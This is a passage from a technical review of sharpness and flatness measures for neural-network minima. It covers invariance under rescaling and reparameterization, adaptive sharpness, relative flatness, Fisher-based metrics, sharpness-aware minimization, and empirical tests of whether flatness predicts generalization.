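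A change of coordinates turns the Hessian H at a minimum into JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new coordinates. If we describe the two-weight network by s = ln a and t = ln b, the loss becomes ½(eˢ⁺ᵗ − 1)², and all four entries of the Hessian are 1 at every minimum. The sharpness, measured by the top eigenvalue, is then 2 at every minimum, including (10, 0.1), where it is 100.01 in the original weights.

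A change of coordinates can also alter the sharpness of a single minimum without affecting the others. Dinh and colleagues describe coordinates that differ from the original ones only inside a ball around the chosen minimum. Near the centre, distances are stretched or compressed by a fixed factor, and in a surrounding shell the coordinates gradually return to the original ones. Stretching distances tenfold near the centre divides the curvatures there by 100, and compressing them tenfold multiplies the curvatures by 100. Doing this separately for several minima can put them in any order of sharpness.

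This argument is more general than the rescaling argument, but it is weaker against some claims. Anyone who claims that flatness explains performance on new data has to specify the coordinates, since the data do not single any out. But a claim about where training ends can be based on the coordinates in which the starting weights are drawn and gradient descent takes its steps. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that ordinary gradient descent follows a different path if those coordinates are changed. Knowing that a minimum looks flat in some other coordinates therefore does not tell us whether training would find it.

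Kristiadi and colleagues also show that sharpness doesn't depend on the coordinates if the rule for measuring distance is transformed with them. This solves only one of the two problems, because rescaling the weights can still change the sharpness. If distance is measured in the original weights, the sharpness is 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and 2 at (1, 1) in every coordinate system. Their paper leaves symmetries such as rescaling for future work.

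Weight normalization is a common training technique that involves both kinds of change. It replaces a vector of weights w by a scale s and a vector v, with w = s · v/‖v‖, and trains s and v instead. For w = (3, 4), the scale is 5 and v can be (3, 4), (30, 40) or any other positive multiple. The curvature with respect to v at (30, 40) is a hundredth of the curvature at (3, 4), because turning a longer vector by the same angle takes a larger move. No other weight has to change to compensate, so changing the length of v can make the nonzero curvatures with respect to v as small or as large as one likes. It can also make the sharpness in random subspaces as low as one likes, although Dinh and colleagues could not undermine that measure by rescaling a ReLU network.

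Reparameterizing a network can change an actual estimate by a large amount. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network and used a standard approximation, based on the determinant of the Hessian, to estimate the logarithm of its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over weights drawn from a prior distribution. The estimate was −212.7 in the ordinary weights and −227.1 after they rewrote the network with weight normalization, which left its function unchanged. The term for the fit to the data was −143.4 in both cases. The difference of 14.4 between the estimates corresponds to a factor of nearly two million in the evidence. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra parameters that weight normalization adds and to the way the determinant changes with the coordinates.

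### Whether training reaches the sharp copies

The theorems show that sharp copies of a good solution exist, but they don't show that training ends at them. Gradient descent with step size η cannot converge to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, as *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) notes. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. In the two-weight network, this limit rules out (10, 0.1) and every other minimum where a is above about 4.5 or below about 0.22, but it still allows copies up to ten times as sharp as the flattest one.

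The starting weights narrow the range further. With infinitely small steps, a changes at the rate −(ab − 1)b and b at the rate −(ab − 1)a, so a² and b² change equally fast and a² − b² stays constant. Training that starts at (0.5, 0.3) ends at about (1.04, 0.96), where the sharpness is 2.006. To end at (10, 0.1), it has to start with a at about 10 or more. If the starting value of a is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the chance of this is below 10⁻²².

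Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove the same law for every hidden unit of a ReLU network. The squared length of a unit's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant when training takes infinitely small steps. Summing over units shows that the difference in squared length between neighbouring layers also stays constant. The usual random initializations make these differences small, so training that follows the law closely does not reach very unbalanced copies. In Ginsburg's chains of single weights, a penalty on large weights makes the imbalance shrink exponentially over time.

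Noise can instead push training toward sharper solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses deep linear networks trained on noisy labels with small steps. These networks have infinitely many copies of each solution, with no upper limit on sharpness. SGD ends at copies where its gradients fluctuate least, all of which have the same sharpness. These are the flattest copies only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. If one output is much noisier than another, SGD ends at a sharper copy, and a large enough imbalance can make it arbitrarily sharp. In experiments with other architectures, including transformers, Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions when the label noise was less even.

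The two results are compatible because the law of Du and colleagues leaves out SGD noise, which can move the weights along the set of minima. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce copies as extreme as those in the theorems, but we cannot assume that it produces the flattest copy. Zhang and colleagues tested the stability of a rescaled network directly by rescaling it in the middle of training, and its sharpness jumped and then fell again.

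### From one point to a function's share of weight space

The prior mass P(f) covers all the weights that compute f, so it includes (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and every other rescaled copy. Moving from one copy to another changes where we measure curvature but doesn't change P(f). This is why Zhang and colleagues treat prior mass as more robust than flatness at a point.

The two-weight network illustrates this, with its low-loss region in place of a function. Suppose a and b both come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The probability that they land in the strip where ab is between 0.9 and 1.1, with a positive, is about 1.3%, although the strip has infinite area. Rescaling maps the strip onto itself, so this probability is the same whichever copy we start from. More than 99% of it lies where a is between ⅓ and 3. The minima in that range have a sharpness of at most about 9.1, and all the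 sharper copies lie outside it.

Changing coordinates also leaves prior mass unchanged, provided that one converts the starting distribution along with the weights. A distribution that is uniform in a and b is not uniform in ln a and ln b, so one has to specify the distribution.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, answer Dinh and colleagues along these lines. They use the Bayesian evidence, which is an average over all weights and so does not depend on how we describe them. In their approximation, sharpness affects the evidence only through the ratio of each curvature to λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights. If we describe a weight by a number a tenth as large, the curvature and λ both grow by a factor of 100, so the ratio stays the same.

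This reply works well against the argument from coordinates but less directly against rescaling, because moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the same weight space does not change λ. The move raises the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) from λ to about 50λ and also changes the curvature, so approximating the evidence around the second point gives a different answer from approximating it around the first. The exact evidence avoids this problem because it includes both points. Smith and Le acknowledge in a footnote that their approximation can depend on the parameterization even though the evidence does not.

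The same caution applies to estimating a function's share of weight space from one trained network. Measured at right angles to the curve of minima, the strip is about 0.14 wide at (1, 1) and 0.02 wide at (10, 0.1). An estimate based on the local width would differ sevenfold between the two points, even before accounting for how likely each point is under the starting distribution.

Knowing P(f) exactly is not enough to predict which function training will find. Suppose we draw random starting weights and then rescale every draw so that its layers are badly unbalanced. Each network still computes the same function, so P(f) is unchanged for every f. But gradient descent behaves differently from the two starts, because rescaling makes the gradients larger for the weights it shrinks and smaller for the weights it enlarges. *Path-SGD* (2015) reports that SGD did far worse from the unbalanced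 start on images of handwritten digits.

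## Choosing a measure that does not change under rescaling

Multiplying a layer's weights by α divides the curvatures within that layer by α² and multiplies the squared size of the weights by α², so the product of the two stays constant. Most attempts to make sharpness unchanged under rescaling use this cancellation for whole layers, single hidden units or single weights. A few also remove other symmetries of the network, or any dependence on coordinates. The more a measure removes, the more its result depends on a choice that the network and its training data do not determine.

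### Multiplying by the size of a layer

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the top eigenvalue, or the trace, of the Hessian with respect to one layer's weights w by ‖w‖², the sum of that layer's squared weights. For a whole network, it adds up the layers' values or takes the largest. In the two-weight network with weights a and b, the value for each layer is a²b², which is 1 at every minimum from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01). This measure takes little more computation than ordinary sharpness.

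To test the measure, Petzka and colleagues rescaled the layers of trained image classifiers by random factors between 5 and 25. The measure's values did not change, while the plain top eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian lost most of their correlation with the gap between test and training error.

The measure fails when we rescale a single hidden unit. Suppose a network has two hidden units, with incoming weights a₁ and a₂ and outgoing weights b₁ and b₂, and one training example with input 1 and target 2. If all four weights are 1, the first layer has ‖a‖² = 2 and a Hessian trace of b₁² + b₂² = 2, so the layer's value is 2 × 2 = 4. If we then multiply a₁ by 10 and divide b₁ by 10, the function stays the same, but the layer's value becomes 101 × 1.01, or about 102.

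In an appendix, Petzka and colleagues offer a version for single units, wᵀHw, where w holds the unit's incoming weights and H is the Hessian for those weights alone. In the example, this equals 1 for each hidden unit before and after the rescaling. But wᵀHw measures curvature only in the direction in which all the incoming weights grow or shrink by the same factor. For a unit with 1,000 incoming weights, it leaves out the curvature in the 999 other independent directions.

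### Relative flatness

A later measure covers more directions. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, treat a layer as a matrix w that multiplies the features φ, the signals arriving from the layers before it. If the features change from φ to φ + Aφ for some matrix A, the layer's output becomes w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. Changing the features therefore has the same effect as changing the weights by wA. Relative flatness is the total curvature along moves of this kind:

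κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ)

The sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t of the matrix, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the dot product of two rows, and Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives with respect to one weight from each row. Despite the name, a large κ means a sharp minimum. If A has random entries of +1 or −1 and u = wA, then uᵀHu equals κ on average. Averaging uᵀHu over random draws of A therefore estimates κ without computing each Hₛₜ separately, and each draw takes one Hessian-vector product.

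For the first layer of the network with two hidden units, κ is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)², which is 4 in every rescaled copy. For the second layer it is ‖a‖²‖b‖², which again rises from 4 to 102, because rescaling a hidden unit changes the features that the second layer receives. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the training sample and multiplying the matching weights by the same number. (Their theorem uses the variance, but the scales cancel only with the standard deviation.) After this step, rescaling any layer or unit leaves κ unchanged, but κ still describes only one layer, which the researcher has to choose.

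Researchers often replace κ with an upper bound for a classifier's last layer, ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), where W is the layer's weight matrix, h the features and p the predicted probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound changes under a symmetry other than rescaling. Classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between outputs. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the outputs equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it can make ‖W‖² arbitrarily large.

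For example, a classifier with two classes and a single feature of 1 makes the same predictions with the weights (1, −1) as with (11, 9). Its relative flatness is 0.42 either way, but the bound rises from 0.42 to 42. Subtracting the average row of the weight matrix from every row fixes this, and Opazo proves that it gives the lowest bound of any shift applied equally to all rows. The flaw matters because other researchers have used the bound as a training penalty. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, Opazo found that the uncorrected penalty pushed classifiers with identical predictions toward different predictions.

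### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and co-authors proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. They scale each perturbation by the weight it acts on, so that wᵢ becomes wᵢ(1 + cᵢ), and look for the largest rise in loss when the vector c has length at most r. This makes the measure invariant to rescaling. Keskar and colleagues searched a box in which each weight could change by at most r(|wᵢ| + 1). Without the added 1, their measure would also have been invariant.

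For small r, the rise in loss depends on the scaled Hessian, whose entries are wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ. Suppose a rescaling multiplies each weight wᵢ by a positive number sᵢ without changing the function. The rescaling divides Hᵢⱼ by sᵢsⱼ and multiplies wᵢwⱼ by sᵢsⱼ, so the scaled Hessian stays the same. This holds whether we rescale layers or single units.

In the two-weight network with target 1, scaling turns the diagonal entries of the Hessian, b² and a², into a²b², and the off-diagonal entries, which are 1, into ab. Since ab = 1, all four scaled entries are 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The top eigenvalue is therefore 2 at every minimum, including (10, 0.1), where the top eigenvalue of the unscaled Hessian is 100.01. The invariance also holds for larger perturbations, because the perturbed output, ab(1 + c₁)(1 + c₂), depends on the weights only through their product. At r = 0.1, the highest loss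 is about 0.011 at every minimum.

Adaptive sharpness takes hardly more computation than ordinary sharpness. Multiplying the scaled Hessian by a vector requires one ordinary Hessian-vector product, with an elementwise multiplication by the weights before and after it.

Adaptive sharpness doesn't perturb a weight of exactly zero, so that weight adds nothing to the sharpness however steeply the loss rises around it. Adding a small constant to |wᵢ| lets the weight move but makes the measure depend somewhat on scale again. Adaptive sharpness also changes when we add the same vector to every row of a softmax layer, even though the predictions stay the same. For the classifier with weights (1, −1), the top eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian is 0.21, and for the equivalent weights (11, 9) it is 21. Ordinary sharpness is the same for both, because adding a constant to all the weights doesn't change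 distances in weight space.

### Adaptive sharpness and the logarithms of the weights

A positive weight can be written as w = eˢ, where s is its logarithm. Raising s by a small amount c multiplies w by about 1 + c, so a perturbation in proportion to the weight is an ordinary perturbation of its logarithm. (For a negative weight, s is the logarithm of its size.) Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the logarithms gives

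∂²L/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ, plus wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ when i = j.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the scaled Hessian equals the Hessian with respect to the logarithms of the weights. Adaptive sharpness there is therefore ordinary sharpness in those coordinates. This is why the matrix of four ones also appeared in the previous section, when we described the two-weight network by ln a and ln b.

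Turning adaptive sharpness into a volume without further correction therefore means adopting a uniform measure over log-weights. Under that measure, the range from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10. Training does not start from such a distribution. If the initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 0.7% of them have a size between 0.001 and 0.01, and about 32% have a size between 1 and 10.

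This can change a comparison between two solutions by a large factor. Suppose one solution has a weight of 1 with curvature 1, and another has a weight of 0.01 with curvature 10,000. Both have w²h = 1, so they are equally flat by the adaptive measure. With a loss cutoff of 0.005, the larger weight can move by 0.1 either way and the smaller one by 0.001. The probability that a draw from the bell curve lands in the weight's range is 0.048 for the larger weight and 0.0008 for the smaller one, a ratio of about 60. If the solutions had this same difference in 100 independent weights, the ratio would be about 10¹⁷⁸.

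The total volume is also still infinite, because in log-weights the low-loss strip of the two-weight network is about 0.14 wide everywhere and infinitely long. Adaptive sharpness is a reasonable way to test whether two networks tolerate the same percentage errors in their weights, but it does not measure how likely random starting weights are to land near either of them.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have symmetries that mix weights instead of rescaling them. An attention layer multiplies the signal at each position in a text by two matrices to get a query and a key, then compares positions by taking dot products of queries with keys. If we multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix M and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose, the dot products don't change. With queries and keys of length 64, M has 4,096 entries that we can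 choose freely, while rescaling each coordinate separately gives only 64 free numbers.

Adaptive sharpness can change under this mixing. Suppose a query (q₁, q₂) and a key (k₁, k₂) are the weights, and the loss is ½(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ − 1)². One minimum has both vectors equal to (1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the dot product at 1. The ordinary top eigenvalue is 2 at both minima, but the adaptive one falls from 2 to 1. Rescaling has the opposite effect in this example, changing ordinary sharpness but not adaptive sharpness.

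Multiplying the query matrix by M does not change its relative flatness. This measure considers changes to the weights of the form wA, which become MwA after the multiplication and have the same effect on the dot products as before. In 2025, da Silva and co-authors proposed a measure that covers all the weights at once. It defines sharpness on a space in which all equivalent settings of the weights count as a single point.

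### Treating equivalent weights as one point

Treating all weight settings related by rescaling as a single point gives a space that mathematicians call a quotient. In the two-weight network, all positive pairs with the same product ab = c compute the same function, so each curve ab = c becomes one point, labelled c. The loss for a target y is then ½(c − y)², and rescaling the weights cannot change this loss or its curvature with respect to c, because it leaves c unchanged.

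To measure sharpness on this space, we still need a rule for distance. We can't use the ordinary distance between weights, because the distance between two neighbouring curves depends on where along them we measure it, just as the width of the low-loss strip did in the previous section. This problem doesn't arise if the only symmetries are rotations of the weights or reorderings of hidden units, because those preserve ordinary distances.

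There are several ways to fill the gap, and they disagree. Compare a two-weight network that fits a target of 1 with one that fits a target of 3:

| Way of measuring sharpness | Target 1 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a = 1 and take the curvature in b | 1 | 1 |
| Take the top eigenvalue at the flattest rescaled copy | 2 | 6 |
| Take the top eigenvalue of the scaled Hessian | 2 | 18 |

All three measures give the same value for every rescaled copy of a network. But depending on the measure, the network with target 3 is as sharp as the other network, three times as sharp or nine times as sharp, so we need more than invariance to choose between the measures.

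*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves results for any fixed rule of distance on the quotient and leaves the choice of rule open. Its measure is the trace of the Hessian under that rule. When the network fits the training data perfectly under squared loss, the trace equals the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the training examples. The experiments use two-layer ReLU networks with at most 128 hidden units, where the rescaling symmetry can be removed explicitly, for instance by giving every unit an incoming weight vector of length 1. In a representative run, the measure rose as the training loss fell, so this network became sharper during training even after the correction for rescaling. Miyagawa lists cross-entropy, the full symmetry under reordering units and tests on deep networks as open problems.

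The quotient is also not smooth everywhere. Dong and Cheng (2026) explain in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* that smoothness fails where a hidden unit is inactive or two units compute the same feature, because more changes to the weights then leave the function unchanged. Such points are common in networks with more units than necessary.

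We also have to know all the symmetries in advance. One of Dong and Cheng's examples is a network whose hidden units square their inputs. If all its output weights are 1, any rotation that mixes the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, although it neither reorders nor rescales them.

### Adding a metric to the Hessian

A metric is a rule for measuring small distances. It assigns a matrix G to each point, and the squared length of a small move u is uᵀGu. For ordinary distance, G is the identity matrix. Kristiadi and colleagues measure sharpness by the eigenvalues, trace or determinant of G⁻¹H, and prove that none of these depends on the coordinates.

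The proof is short. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new coordinates, H becomes JᵀHJ at a minimum, as in the previous section. The metric describes the same distances in the new coordinates, so G becomes JᵀGJ. The product then becomes

(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀHJ) = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J,

which has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H. Nothing in this argument depends on which metric we started with.

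Invariance to rescaling also requires the rule that produces G to give a matrix that transforms in the same way as the Hessian when the weights are rescaled. The identity matrix fails this test because it is the same everywhere. A diagonal matrix with entries 1/wᵢ² passes, and G⁻¹H then has the same eigenvalues as the scaled Hessian. Adaptive sharpness is therefore the special case in which the metric measures each weight relative to its own size.

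Every metric G also defines a uniform measure, which weights each small region of weight space by √det G. For the adaptive sharpness metric, this factor is the product of 1/|wᵢ| over all the weights, which again gives the uniform measure over log-weights. Choosing a metric for sharpness therefore also sets the reference measure for volume, unless one states a different measure.

The choice can even determine whether sharp or flat minima are preferable. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) consider a calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and assume that its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Ordinary distance is the natural metric if the goal is to recover the best possible weights. Without a penalty on large weights, the expected squared error in the weights is then about tr(H⁻¹)/n for n training examples,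 so sharper minima are better. If the goal is instead to predict new data, and training includes such a penalty, their bound on the gap between test and training loss is lower at flatter minima.

### The Fisher information as the metric

The most common choice is the Fisher information, F, which measures how much a change in the weights alters the network's predictions. To compute it, one draws labels from the network's own predicted distribution, takes the gradient g of each label's log-probability, and averages the matrices ggᵀ. Recomputing F in new coordinates gives the correctly converted matrix, so one doesn't need to track the metric separately. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the predictions, so F passes that test too. Jang and co-authors proposed a sharpness measure based on F in 2022, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah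 and Dutta, 2026) uses tr(F⁻¹H).

At a perfect fit under squared loss, however, this ratio loses almost all its information. Squared loss corresponds to predicting a bell curve of standard deviation 1 around the output f(x). For a network with one output and n training examples, the Fisher information on the training inputs is

F = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xₖ)∇f(xₖ)ᵀ

and the Hessian of the halved squared error is

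H = (1/n) Σ [∇f(xₖ)∇f(xₖ)ᵀ + (f(xₖ) − yₖ)∇²f(xₖ)].

When the network fits every example, f(xₖ) − yₖ is zero, so H and F are equal. F⁻¹H then has eigenvalue 1 in every direction in which the loss curves. F is zero in the remaining directions and can't be inverted there, so we have to leave them out. The trace of F⁻¹H is then the number of curved directions.

The number of curved directions hardly depends on the solution. Each training example contributes at most one, and a network with many more weights than examples will normally have exactly one per example. With 50,000 examples, the trace is then 50,000 and the top eigenvalue is 1, whether the solution does well or badly on new data. In the two-weight network, the result is 1 for every rescaled copy and every target.

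Dong and Cheng build their metric directly from the outputs on the training inputs. For squared loss, this metric is the same matrix F, so their measure also counts directions at a perfect fit. They also assume that the known symmetries account for every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. For a two-layer network with m hidden units and d inputs, this assumption requires at least m × d training examples. A network with 100 hidden units and 784-pixel images would need 78,400 examples, more than the 60,000 training images in the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

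With cross-entropy, the two matrices are usually close but not equal. Shoham and colleagues prove that they are equal for a calibrated model under the assumption above, and note that earlier work found that F approximates H well at the minima of neural networks. Much of the variation in tr(F⁻¹H) between such minima may therefore come from the remaining differences between F and H, or from how researchers approximate the inverse.

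The approximation matters because F is far too large to invert for a big network, and in networks with more weights than data it has no inverse at all. Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries and add a small constant λ to each entry of F before dividing. They acknowledge that this estimate is not exactly invariant. Suppose we could use the full matrices and F equals H. Adding λ then turns the trace into

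Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Now minima can get different values, but only because of λ, whose size refers to the original weights. With λ = 1, the two-weight network gets 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). The constant that makes the measure informative also makes it depend on rescaling again.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that SGD favours minima with a low tr(F⁻¹H). In their approximation, the probability that training ends near a minimum is proportional to 1/√det H. They introduce F by rewriting this expression, but concede that the rewriting is an algebraic identity and that the probability depends only on H. The argument therefore gives no independent reason to use F as the metric.

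### Metrics that keep the differences between solutions

If the metric comes from predictions on inputs outside the training set, F and H no longer cancel. For example, suppose the small network from the first section has a second hidden unit that is active only at negative inputs. Its single training example fixes the slope c at positive inputs but leaves the slope v at negative inputs free. A metric based on the outputs at 1 and −1 gives equal weight to changes in c and v, while the training loss curves only in c. In these coordinates G⁻¹H has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction that changes predictions on new inputs without changing the training loss. This metric suits someone who cares about predictions on a known set of inputs. However, its uniform measure spreads weight over distinguishable predictions, and random starting weights do not have to follow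 that distribution.

Another option is to use the optimizer's own metric. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent uses ordinary distance, while Adam, which adapts the step for each weight, uses a metric based on the squared gradients. When they included this metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's. The optimizer's metric suits questions about whether an optimizer is stable at a minimum, because the optimizer takes its steps in that metric.

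The starting distribution is the natural basis for the measure when the question is how likely random weights are to land in a region. If each weight starts as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵢ, measuring the weight in units of σᵢ gives a diagonal metric with entries 1/σᵢ². Smith and Le's ratio of curvature to the strength of the weight penalty works the same way, because such a penalty corresponds to a normal prior.

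Shoham and colleagues use the sum Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) and set λ to the strength of the weight penalty in training. They call it the soft rank, because each direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature hᵢ is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. As λ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which no rescaling can change. Computing the soft rank for the full matrix takes a lot of computation, so they also test approximations that treat each layer separately and need less. They add that the rescaling argument does not apply when training includes a weight penalty, because rescaling changes the penalty but not the function. In the two-weight network, adding a small penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) replaces the curve of minima with a single minimum at a = b = √(1 − λ).

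None of the metrics based on the starting distribution or on a weight penalty is invariant to rescaling, which is correct for estimating probabilities. Starting weights are less likely to land near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), and a measure that gives both points the same value discards this difference. Only the total probability of all the rescaled copies should stay the same under rescaling, and adjusting the curvature at one point cannot give that total.

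The table below shows how each measure responds to five changes that don't affect the network's predictions. "New coordinates" means recomputing the measure from scratch after the change and, in rows with an explicit metric, also converting the metric to the new coordinates.

| Measure | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one hidden unit | Shifting all softmax rows | Mixing queries and keys | New coordinates |
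|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue or trace of H | Changes | Changes | Same | Same for rotations only | Changes |
| Squared layer norm times curvature | Same | Changes | Changes | Same for rotations only | Changes |
| Relative flatness of one layer, with normalized features | Same | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Soft rank | Same only as λ → 0 | Same only as λ → 0 | Same | Same only as λ → 0 | Same only as λ → 0 |
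| Sharpness on a quotient, with a fixed metric | Same if divided out | Same if divided out | Same if divided out | Same if divided out | Same |
| G⁻¹H, with ordinary distance in the original weights | Changes | Changes | Same | Same for rotations only | Same |
| G⁻¹H, with the exact Fisher information | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

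## Checking whether flatness predicts performance on new data

A measure of sharpness can pass every test in the table above and still fail to predict how well a network performs on new data. To check, researchers train many networks, measure the sharpness of each, and compare it with the error on examples kept out of training. Their conclusions differ, largely because they compare different groups of networks and measure sharpness at different stages of training.

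### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues prompted much of this work by comparing batch sizes. They trained each of six combinations of network and dataset with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch networks reached sharper minima and were less accurate on new data, by as much as five percentage points. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise from small batches drives SGD out of sharp minima.

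The reply was that a higher learning rate can offset the effect of a larger batch. The noise in SGD grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, credit Jastrzebski and co-authors with linking that ratio to sharpness in 2017. In the same year, Goyal and co-authors raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, and their image classifier was about as accurate when trained on batches of 8,192 as on batches of 256.

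*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that learning rate, batch size and momentum all change the same training noise. A study that varies all three may therefore show only one trend, in which noise affects both sharpness and test error, rather than an effect of sharpness itself.

### Training for flatness

Foret and co-authors turned the idea into a training method in 2021. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each step works as follows:

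1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and climb a fixed distance ρ in that direction, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at this worse point.
3. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from the worse point.

Each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one. The gradient at the worse point is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, so SAM moves farther than ordinary gradient descent along directions of high curvature.

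In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², suppose a is 2 and b is 0.55, so the output is 1.1. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first climbs to about (2.03, 0.65), where the output is 1.31 and the gradient is about (0.20, 0.63). With a learning rate of 0.1, it then applies that gradient to the original point and moves to (1.980, 0.487), while gradient descent would move to (1.995, 0.530). The flattest minimum is where a and b are equal. The SAM step reduces the imbalance a² − b² by 0.015 and the gradient descent step reduces it by only 0.0004, so SAM is moving toward a flatter minimum. In this network, the extra flatness doesn't improve performance on new data, because all the minima compute the same function.

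In real networks, SAM usually improves accuracy. Deng and Pang compared it with SGD on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Across three architectures, SAM raised test accuracy by 0.55 to 0.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.2 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. In one of the CIFAR-100 networks, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from 290.5 to 166.6.

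They also trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, a larger ρ went with a smaller top eigenvalue, and the relationship was statistically significant in 49. SAM therefore reduces this kind of sharpness, but accuracy dropped again when ρ became too large.

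### Whether lower sharpness explains the gains

Another result from the same 900 networks fits badly with the idea that flatness causes the improvement. Deng and Pang prove, under simplifying assumptions, that SAM is only stable at minima whose top eigenvalue is below a limit proportional to the cube root of b/(2ρη²), where b is the batch size and η the learning rate. A higher limit allows sharper minima, so if flatness improved accuracy, settings with a higher limit should have lower test accuracy. Over the whole grid, they had higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 between the limit and accuracy. This correlation may partly reflect that some of the grid's radii and learning rates were too large to train well.

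In 2023, Wen and co-authors showed theoretically that some of the flattest networks that fit a training set perform badly on new data. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) describes Wen and co-authors' example, a two-layer network with biases that learns the exclusive-or of two bits from inputs made up of +1s and −1s. Every training input is a corner of the region that the inputs span, so a hidden unit with a bias can respond to that input alone. The network can therefore memorize the labels one by one and still be as flat as possible. Wen and co-authors also found a variant in which some of the flattest networks still perform badly on new data, but training that minimizes sharpness ends at networks that perform well. Flatness can't be the whole explanation there, because it doesn't distinguish the good networks from the bad.

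SAM can even produce networks that are sharper by other measures. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks with and without SAM, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same data order. They measured relative flatness, κ, which is larger at sharper minima. The table gives their averages for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the gap they report.

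| Radius ρ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 22 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 4,156 |

The most accurate network is about 140 times as sharp as the one trained without SAM. Training on randomly rotated and cropped images (data augmentation) had a similar effect. Together with SAM at ρ = 0.05, it raised test accuracy to 90.8% and κ to 4,971.

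The largest increases in κ come with a drop in training accuracy, so they may simply reflect less confident predictions. With cross-entropy, greater confidence lowers both κ and the Hessian's eigenvalues. A network that still gets 7% of its training images wrong is much less confident than one that has fitted them all, so it will look sharper whatever kind of solution it has found. The augmented networks also fell slightly short of a perfect fit. The rise from 35 to 75 at ρ = 0.05 is harder to explain this way, although two networks with perfect training accuracy can still differ in confidence.

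Mason-Williams and colleagues propose instead that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the networks were sharper when the rings were closer. A sharp minimum can therefore result from a problem that requires a precise boundary rather than from memorization.

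The pattern also depended on which networks they grouped together. Among networks trained without regularization, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, but sharpness did not matter among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. When they combined all the networks, the better ones were often sharper.

### Large networks and fine-tuning

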